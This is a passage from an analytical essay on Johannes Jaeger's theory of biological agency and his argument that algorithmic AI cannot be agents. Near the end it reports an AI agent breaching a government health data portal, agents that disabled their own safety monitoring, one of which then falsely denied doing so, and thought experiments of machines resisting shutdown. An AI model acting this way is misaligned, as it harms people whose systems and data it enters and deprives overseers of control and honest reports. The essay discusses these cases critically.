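None of the three processes in the circle can begin until the others are running, which Hofmeyr calls the starting problem. Cells today avoid it because they come from other cells, but the first cells had no cells to come from. The model shows what an explanation of life's origin would have to account for, but it does not provide that explanation.

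### What agency adds to evolution

In his 2024 chapter, Jaeger used closure to argue that evolution requires agents. In a standard account by the geneticist Richard Lewontin, natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in survival or reproduction. Jaeger thinks these conditions leave out how an organism acquires the ability to reproduce.

A molecule that only copied itself could not evolve into anything complicated. To copy a long genome accurately, a cell needs enzymes that correct errors, but only a long genome can code for those enzymes. The chemist Manfred Eigen identified this paradox in the 1970s. By contrast, sets of molecules that speed up one another's production maintain themselves well but vary too little for selection to work on.

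Jaeger therefore follows the philosopher James Griesemer, who takes the basic unit of evolution to be a "reproducer". A reproducer passes some of its material to its offspring, which must develop before they can reproduce. According to Jaeger, this life cycle requires organizational continuity, which requires closure, and closure brings agency. He concludes that everything that can evolve by natural selection is an agent or contains agents. Viruses meet this condition only together with their hosts, whose cells they need in order to reproduce.

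Jaeger calls agency a "fourth perspective" on evolution. Griesemer had distinguished three perspectives, on what evolves, why it evolves and how. The fourth would cover how organisms' own activity affects evolution, for example when they alter their surroundings. Jaeger wants to use it alongside the other three. He follows William Wimsatt, a philosopher of science who argues that several partial views are more useful than one grand synthesis because people have limited minds and reality is complex.

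The argument makes agency a condition of evolution, but it does not show that agency causes any particular evolutionary change. If closure implies agency by definition, finding closure in everything that evolves does not show that agency affects how it evolves. When asked on Brain Inspired in 2021 how important the new perspective would be, Jaeger said he had no idea and that agency might turn out to be completely unimportant, but he complained that nobody had looked.

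### Relevance realization and the regress argument

An organism with a goal must still pick out what matters for it. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), which Jaeger wrote with Anna Riedl, Alex Djedovic, John Vervaeke and Denis Walsh, placed this ability at the core of agency. Vervaeke had developed the idea of relevance realization to explain human thought, and the paper extended it to all organisms.

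Jaeger and his co-authors took the distinction between small and large worlds from the statistician Leonard Savage. A small world is fully specified in advance. Chess is one, because its rules define the pieces, the legal moves and what counts as winning. A large world contains ill-defined problems, and nobody can list beforehand everything that might matter in it. They hold that organisms live in a large world, while algorithms operate in small ones.

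What matters also depends on the organism. A single-celled paramecium is so small that water is like syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. A porpoise hardly notices the water's thickness, but its shape must let water flow past easily.

The simplest example is a bacterium that swims towards nutrients and away from toxins by changing how often its flagella, the threads that propel it, alter their motion. It has no awareness of either. Its ancestors survived because they responded in this way, and the inherited response works like an expectation of more food ahead. The expectation can be wrong, and the signals conflict when food and toxins lie in the same direction.

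Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm could fully account for this ability. Their main argument is a regress:

1. To solve a problem, an algorithm needs a search space, a defined set of possible solutions.
2. To define that set, something must first determine which features of the situation are relevant.
3. If a second algorithm does this, it needs a search space of its own.
4. Something must define that search space as well, and so on without end.

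Since organisms do manage to find what is relevant, Jaeger and his co-authors conclude that they must do it in some other way.

The paper argues that inherited or learned shortcuts do not remove the need to judge relevance. A shortcut works only in some situations, so an organism must first recognise what kind of situation it is in, which already requires such a judgement.

This answer is convincing for a person choosing between several rules of thumb, but much less so for the bacterium. Its receptors respond to some molecules and not others, so it never has to pick out sugar from an endless list of features. Natural selection shaped the receptors over many generations and each cell inherits them, so the regress ends here with a mechanism the bacterium never chose. Jaeger and his co-authors themselves call the bacterium's behaviour an "evolved automatism".

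They could reply that evolution is not an algorithm, because it has no fixed set of possibilities to search. Jaeger often uses an example from the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman: a screwdriver can also pry open a door, and nobody could list all its possible uses in advance. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what people can list. A process can follow fixed rules and still produce results that nobody could predict without running it, as Jaeger accepts for computer programs. The regress argument therefore shows that a search needs a starting point from somewhere else, but not that the source of that starting point lies beyond computation.

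### Whether life is computable

Rosen offered a more mathematical argument. In 1991, he claimed to have proved that an organism has no complete computable model because it is "closed to efficient causation". By this he meant that everything that does the making in an organism, such as its enzymes, is also something the organism makes. He expressed the idea in three equations:

$$B = f(A), \qquad f = \Phi(B), \qquad \Phi = B(f)$$

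Here $A$ is the incoming energy and material, $f$ is metabolism, including its enzymes, and $B$ is what metabolism produces. The function $\Phi$, which Rosen called repair, uses $B$ to renew $f$. But something must also renew $\Phi$, and the series could again continue endlessly. Rosen closed the circle by having $B$ renew $\Phi$. Each of $f$, $\Phi$ and $B$ is therefore both a product and a producer.

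Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, translated the circle into lambda calculus. This is a formal language in which the same expression can be a function or the thing a function acts on. It can express anything that a computer can compute. In its notation, $fA$ means that $f$ acts on $A$, and combining Rosen's equations leaves one unknown:

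$$f = ((fA)f)(fA)$$

Lambda calculus has a standard operator, $Y$, that solves any equation of the form $f = Mf$, because $YM = M(YM)$. Rosen's circle therefore has a solution that a programmer can write down. A computer evaluating it by repeated substitution would never finish, because each step adds another $f$ at the front. The formula also contains no chemistry. But it counts strongly against the claim that circularity alone puts life beyond computation.

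Rosen distinguished between a model, which must have the same pattern of causes as the original, and a simulation, which need not. No computer makes its own processor as it runs, so no computer has the closure of a cell. Mossio and colleagues accepted this part of Rosen's view but argued that a computer could still simulate closure. They added that closure might not capture everything essential about life, and that a fuller definition could create obstacles to computation.

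Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho had already argued that Rosen's proof was flawed, and A. H. Louie, a defender of Rosen, had rejected their criticism as wrong and irrelevant. In *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) described closure itself as uncontroversial, but found confusion about the logic Rosen used to reach it and much argument about his conclusion that nobody can simulate an organism.

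Jaeger accepts that closure can be simulated, but denies that it can be simulated completely. He wrote in 2023 that programs able to rewrite their own rules can reproduce its circular dynamics. In his view, Rosen's argument resembles Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. He told Brain Inspired that this does not stop anyone from using numbers. By analogy, biologists can simulate an organism, but the organism can always do something the simulation does not include.

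Gödel proved his theorems, but their extension to organisms is disputed. Jaeger and colleagues wrote that Rosen had shown his conjecture "in a mathematically rigorous manner", which is too strong given the objections to his proof. Jaeger's version is weaker than the claim that closure has no computable model. Weather simulations are incomplete too, so incompleteness sets organisms apart only if organisms can do things that no simulation could reproduce even in principle. Jaeger points to the new functions that arise in evolution, but it is hard to test whether these are beyond every possible program or only beyond those written so far.

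The rest of his theory does not depend on this claim. Mossio, who helped develop the account of closure that Jaeger uses, was also first author on the paper that made closure computable.

### Criticism and the search for experiments

Some of the sharpest critics know Jaeger's work well. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2024) examined the claim that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain organisms' agency, and found it theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. DiFrisco has written several papers with Jaeger, who thanked both of them for their comments on his chapter about evolution.

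DiFrisco and Gawne, who call agency "a concept without a research program" in their subtitle, argue that natural selection can produce goal-directed behaviour without any inherent agency. They also argue that biologists can reject the idea that genes determine everything, and recognise that wholes affect their parts, without adopting the agency perspective. They regard agency as a psychological concept that is useful only where psychological explanations are.

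The bacterium supports their case. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr explained apparently purposeful behaviour as a program produced by natural selection. Jaeger rejects this view, objecting that it leaves the organism with no goals of its own. But an evolved automatism is very close to what Mayr described. Jaeger's theory also explains why the behaviour matters to the bacterium, which will die if it cannot maintain itself. This changes how we interpret the behaviour, but it does not obviously improve predictions of where the bacterium will swim.

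Jaeger acknowledges the lack of experiments. He told Brain Inspired in 2021 that bringing these ideas to the laboratory bench was "a big challenge" and one of his main aims. His 2024 chapter still described the organizational account as largely disconnected from experimental work on how cells regulate themselves. The theory of agency does not yet have a test like those in his earlier research, where his group could compare a gene circuit with measurements from a mutant embryo and find out where the circuit failed.

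López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, tried to make such tests possible. They complained that the field has many suggestive descriptions of agency but few experimental thresholds for deciding what counts as an agent. They extended Hofmeyr's model to include the different speeds at which constraints act, decay and form again. They also distinguished agency from autonomy, in which a system renews its own constraints, and from goal-directedness, in which it tends to maintain the conditions for its survival. In their account, an agent must also adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen.

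López-Díaz and Gershenson proposed measurable signs of these abilities, including signs of anticipation. Their proposal is a provisional research plan, but it suggests what could count as evidence against Jaeger. He holds that all organisms anticipate, so a living cell that maintained closure without any sign of anticipation would be a serious problem for his theory.

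## Why he says AI systems are not agents

If agency depends on a system making itself, no computer program in use today has any. Jaeger drew this conclusion in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), written with Andrea Roli, a computer scientist at the University of Bologna, and Stuart Kauffman, the source of Jaeger's screwdriver example. In it, they argued that AGI is impossible as long as AI consists of algorithms. Jaeger then developed the case alone in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, which he posted as a preprint in 2023 and published in a neuroscience journal in February 2024.

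Both papers take their definition of general intelligence from a 2020 book by Herbert Roitblat. It has seven marks:

1. reasoning, especially drawing inferences
2. solving problems
3. learning
4. using common sense
5. setting and adjusting one's own goals
6. dealing with ambiguity and ill-defined situations
7. creating new representations of what one knows

Jaeger claims that people can properly formalize only the first three, and that they can formalize learning only when the knowledge can be stated explicitly. He says AI research deals only with these three and has made very little progress on the other four since a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College set general intelligence as a goal.

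The lack of a formal definition of common sense doesn't settle whether a program can acquire it. Neural networks learned to recognise cats in photographs from examples, though nobody has formalized what a cat looks like. Jaeger would answer that such a program only imitates the ability. That is why he wants to rename the field "algorithmic mimicry", though he told Sheffield in early 2026 that the name was not going to catch on.

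### An engine block and a coconut

The 2022 argument depends on the concept of affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an agent's surroundings offer it, for good or ill. For example, a step affords climbing, and a locked door prevents entry.

Roli and colleagues use the example of an engine block. Its purpose is to drive a car, but it could also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a rack for wine bottles, and someone could crack a coconut on one of its corners. As with the screwdriver, nobody can list every use in advance or deduce one use from another. A planning program could work out that the block can crack coconuts only if it already had the information that the block has hard, sharp corners, that breakable things break when they hit such corners, and that coconuts are breakable. Roli and colleagues say that a program given this information has discovered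 nothing new.

They apply the same reasoning to robots. A robot whose goal is to open a coconut might bump into the block at random and detect a sharp corner. It would have no way to tell that finding the corner was progress and that pushing the block to the left was not. They conclude that organisms can do things that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can.

This is a fair description of planning programs with hand-written rules. But a language model picks up facts about engine blocks and coconuts from text, without a programmer entering them, and can combine them. Roli and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that the training data and set-up still implicitly fix what such a system can represent, and that its designers choose the measure of success used in training.

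That reply makes the claim much harder to test, because if everything a program derives from its data counts as something people put there, no discovery by a program could be evidence against the claim. A person who thinks of the coconut trick also draws on what they have learned about corners and coconuts.

### Where goals come from

The 2024 paper compares organisms and algorithms in three respects, beginning with goals. Nobody gave a cell the task of staying alive, but someone else sets an algorithm's target, even if it is as general as completing phrases in a language. Jaeger grants that programs have purposes and some autonomy. For example, they can select among tasks without direct instruction. But he says they always act on somebody's behalf.

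A program also does no work to keep itself in existence. Anyone can store it, erase it and load it again, and it runs as before. Jaeger does not expect larger models to change this, because he thinks agency depends on how a system is organized, not on its size. He notes that no current AI method is based on self-manufacture.

### A cell makes its own decoder

The second contrast, embodiment, concerns how a system's code relates to its physical parts. Engineers separate the two in a computer as cleanly as they can, so that one machine can run many programs. Jaeger traces this separation to Alan Turing's 1936 model, in which a head moves along a tape, reads one symbol at a time and follows a table that specifies what to write and where to move next. The table can itself be stored on the tape, as programs are stored in a modern computer's memory along with data. But nothing on the tape produces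 the head, just as a program doesn't produce the processor it runs on, which is made in a factory.

A cell also reads a code. Each group of three DNA letters, called a codon, stands for an amino acid or marks the end of a chain. The cell's decoding machinery includes enzymes that match amino acids to codons. The sequences of these enzymes are also in the DNA, so the cell needs existing copies of them to make new ones, as if a Turing machine built its head by reading its tape.

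The DNA sequence alone does not provide a working decoder either, because these enzymes, like the salt pumps in Hofmeyr's model, must fold before they work. The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee calls this mutual dependence of symbols and matter "semantic closure". Jaeger concludes that organisms are in this sense the exact opposite of computers.

The biology here is sound, although code and cell are somewhat easier to separate than this suggests. In 2010, Craig Venter's institute put a synthetic bacterial genome into a cell of a related species, and the cell's descendants took on the characteristics encoded by the new genome. The experiment still needed a living cell to receive the DNA, as Jaeger's account predicts.

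An organism grows its own senses and limbs, while a robot needs someone else to provide its sensors, motors and interfaces. Jaeger argues that to escape this dependence, an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware according to its own goals. This would require a kind of computing that supports agency, an end to the separation of hardware and software, and far more flexible materials than engineers have now. He regards neuromorphic chips, which imitate nervous systems, as a tiny first step. Until AI algorithms can generate their own hardware, he wrote, they will rely on people "to mediate their effect on the world".

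This does not follow from the biology. A person with a cochlear implant hears through a device that engineers designed, and can act on what they hear. Jaeger could say that the rest of the person's body still makes itself, but then his argument rests on self-manufacture, and embodiment adds little to it. A program with a network connection can also affect other computers without a robot body or a person to carry out its suggestions.

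### A world without surprises

The third contrast is between the large world of organisms and the small world of algorithms. Jaeger says that an algorithm has access to its entire world, which is its code, its data and the system it runs on. An organism is tiny compared with its surroundings, sees them from one point of view and has only scarce and often misleading information about them. Jaeger says the problem of relevance does not exist for an algorithm because it has only one frame of reference.

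This fits a chess program better than an AI agent that searches the web. Such an agent sees only the pages it opens, some of which contain false claims, and must choose what to open next. It receives everything in a fixed format, as sequences of symbols from a limited set, but written English also uses a limited set of symbols, and people discuss many ill-defined problems in it.

### Risk, alignment and regulation

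Jaeger calls it "extremely unlikely" that anyone can develop true AGI within the current algorithmic framework of AI research. He thinks that if AGI comes, it will come from a biological laboratory. He also calls it "extremely unlikely" that an AGI with aims that conflict with human ones will run free outside the computing environment people set up for it. This second claim is about AGI and does not cover AI agents in general.

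He therefore sees the danger in harmful and deceptive uses of narrow AI, which he takes to include language models. He understands alignment as adjusting powerful tools to human needs. He calls this an urgent practical problem, mainly for society and politics but also for designers, who he says should make algorithms clearly distinguishable from real agents. He cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who compared counterfeit people to counterfeit money. He writes that regulation is "urgent and indispensable" but does not propose particular rules.

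He later kept to this position but changed his emphasis somewhat. In the 2024 paper he placed himself "very firmly" with those who call language models stochastic parrots, meaning that they stitch together phrases without regard to meaning. By early 2026 he had told Sheffield that it was not a very good term. He preferred to call a language model a complex tool that helps people make sense of things, provided a person is there to do so. He worried about people giving up their own agency to a machine that has none. He wanted developers to slow down, test each step for unintended consequences and ask what a new technology is for.

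In the same interview he said that creating a real artificial agent is possible and would be a disaster. Roli and colleagues had already warned that an AGI able to choose its own goals would "by definition" not share human interests, and that people might be unable to control it. The warning is reasonable, but choosing one's own goals does not by definition lead to different interests, since two people can choose their goals independently and still want the same thing.

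### Against transhumanism

Jaeger also objects to some people's hopes for AI. In a 2023 essay on his website, he criticised what he calls "techno-transcendentalism", which includes the belief that people will upload their minds to computers and live forever. He compared it to the medieval Catholic story of salvation.

He returned to the subject on 28 December 2025 at 39C3, the German hacker congress, in a workshop with an IT security specialist who goes by LJ. Their announcement, *Tech-Transcendentalism as Hypermodern Myth and Neofeudal Ideology* (2025), describes transhumanism as the idea that people can and must take control of human evolution through technology. It argues that superintelligent machines have taken God's place in this story, and that the story hides a political project to enrich a few billionaires at everyone else's expense. Jaeger and LJ thought the story appeals to people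 because they badly want a hopeful vision of the future in a time of crisis.

The announcement unfairly claims that "doomers", who expect AI to wipe out humanity, welcome the prospect. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best known, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to persuade governments to prevent it. Who profits from predictions of superintelligence is also irrelevant to the technical question, because rich people can have selfish reasons to promote a forecast that turns out to be correct.

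### The predictions in 2026

In Jaeger's sense, a program has goals of its own only if it makes and maintains itself, so its performance can't show whether it has them. But he also makes claims in his papers about what algorithms will be unable to do, and two developments in 2026 are relevant to those claims.

In the 2024 paper, Jaeger listed intricate proofs with many steps among the well-defined tasks at which algorithms outperform people. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, fits this description. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026), it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language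 in which a computer checks every step.

The difficult part of his claim concerns how proofs are found, rather than their length. Roli and colleagues accepted that finished proofs are deductive, but they argued that finding them takes creativity. They quoted the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who compared his work on Fermat's last theorem to stumbling around dark rooms until he found the light switch. Each such insight, they wrote, "is not algorithmic". They illustrated the change of perspective this requires with a riddle that looks like algebra but asks the reader to count the closed loops in the printed digits.

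In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. This is strong evidence against the claim that algorithms cannot create new representations. Jaeger could say that the construction was implicit in the axioms of mathematics, but the same is true of every construction that a human mathematician finds.

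This evidence fits his claim about goals much better. The problems were well-defined, and people had posed them long before. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that another large set of results came from a model to which OpenAI gave about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. None of this shows a program deciding for itself which mathematical questions are worth asking.

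In the other development, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to the same article.

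The agent was not an AGI by Jaeger's definition, so the breach does not refute his prediction about AGI running free. But it counts against his expectation that algorithms will need people to mediate their effects. It also undermines the reassurance he drew from his theory, because a program without goals of its own still got into a computer system it was not supposed to enter.

### Harm without goals of its own

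This is an old worry in AI safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine whose only task is to make paperclips, and which uses up everything people need to make more of them. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. In both examples the goal comes from outside the machine, and the machine protects itself although it is not alive.

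Milder versions have occurred. OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

Jaeger discussed the paperclip machine on Balázs Kégl's podcast in 2024. The episode notes summarise one point as "AGI doom only happens in the small world". This seems to mean that a machine can optimise everything only in a world that its program fully describes. That may be a good reason to doubt the most extreme scenario, but a program can break into a database without a complete description of the world.

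Roli and colleagues considered a related objection, that their argument would have no practical importance if observers could not tell real agency from sophisticated mimicry. They replied that their account explains more, because it covers how organisms maintain and repair themselves as well as how they pursue goals. This reply defends the account as biology, but it gives no reason to expect a good mimic to do less harm than a real agent.

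### Whether the definition decides the matter

Jaeger holds that a general intelligence must set its own goals, and that only a system that makes itself can do so. Software does not make itself, so no program qualifies, whatever it achieves. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A system could therefore meet OpenAI's definition but not Jaeger's, even if both sides agreed on everything it did.

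López-Díaz and Gershenson share much of Jaeger's approach but are more cautious about distinguishing organisms from machines. They treat purposes that arise from a system's own organization as one sign of agency among several, and they do not think this sign alone separates every organism from every possible machine.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith made a similar argument, claiming that AGI is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human brain. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, replied in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that they had shown only that it is impossible in practice with current mathematics. Jaeger largely avoids this objection when he limits his argument to the current framework of AI. The 2022 paper is more open to it, because it claims that no Turing machine could ever do everything an organism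 does.

The 2022 paper says that an algorithm's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so none of its actions come from the history of its own organization. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, objected that a language model has such a history in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and in the text of the conversation so far. This is a good objection to the sentence as written. Jaeger later told Sheffield that a chatbot exists only as stored data between prompts, while an organism never stops updating itself, which partly answers the objection.

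He also told Sheffield that his opponents rely on an unproven assumption of their own, that minds are machines. This is a reasonable point against anyone certain that AGI is possible, but it does not help him show that AGI is extremely unlikely.

### The functionalist objection

Functionalists hold that a mental state depends on what it does, not on what it is made of. Dennett was one of them, although Jaeger quotes him with approval on counterfeit people. In a well-known argument, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond to signals in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour never changes, and Chalmers finds it implausible that their experience would fade or suddenly vanish.

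Jaeger writes that living and non-living things differ in organization rather than composition, which is closer to functionalism than his rhetoric suggests. But he requires the organization to be physical, with parts that produce one another. A chip that passes on the same signals as a neuron does not help maintain the body that maintains it. In *The Cyborg Myth*, which he discussed on Brain Inspired on 1 July 2026, he argues that people cannot seamlessly replace themselves with machine parts over time.

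Jaeger usually replies to functionalists that a simulation lacks the properties of the thing it simulates. He told Sheffield that nobody gets wet under a simulated waterfall, an example he thought came from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A functionalist can answer that a simulated calculator still gives correct sums, so the dispute becomes whether agency is more like wetness or arithmetic. Jaeger has the better case when it comes to staying alive, since a simulated cell doesn't feed or repair anything. The comparison with arithmetic is more convincing for solving problems and making plans, which are the abilities that matter most for what AI systems can do to people.
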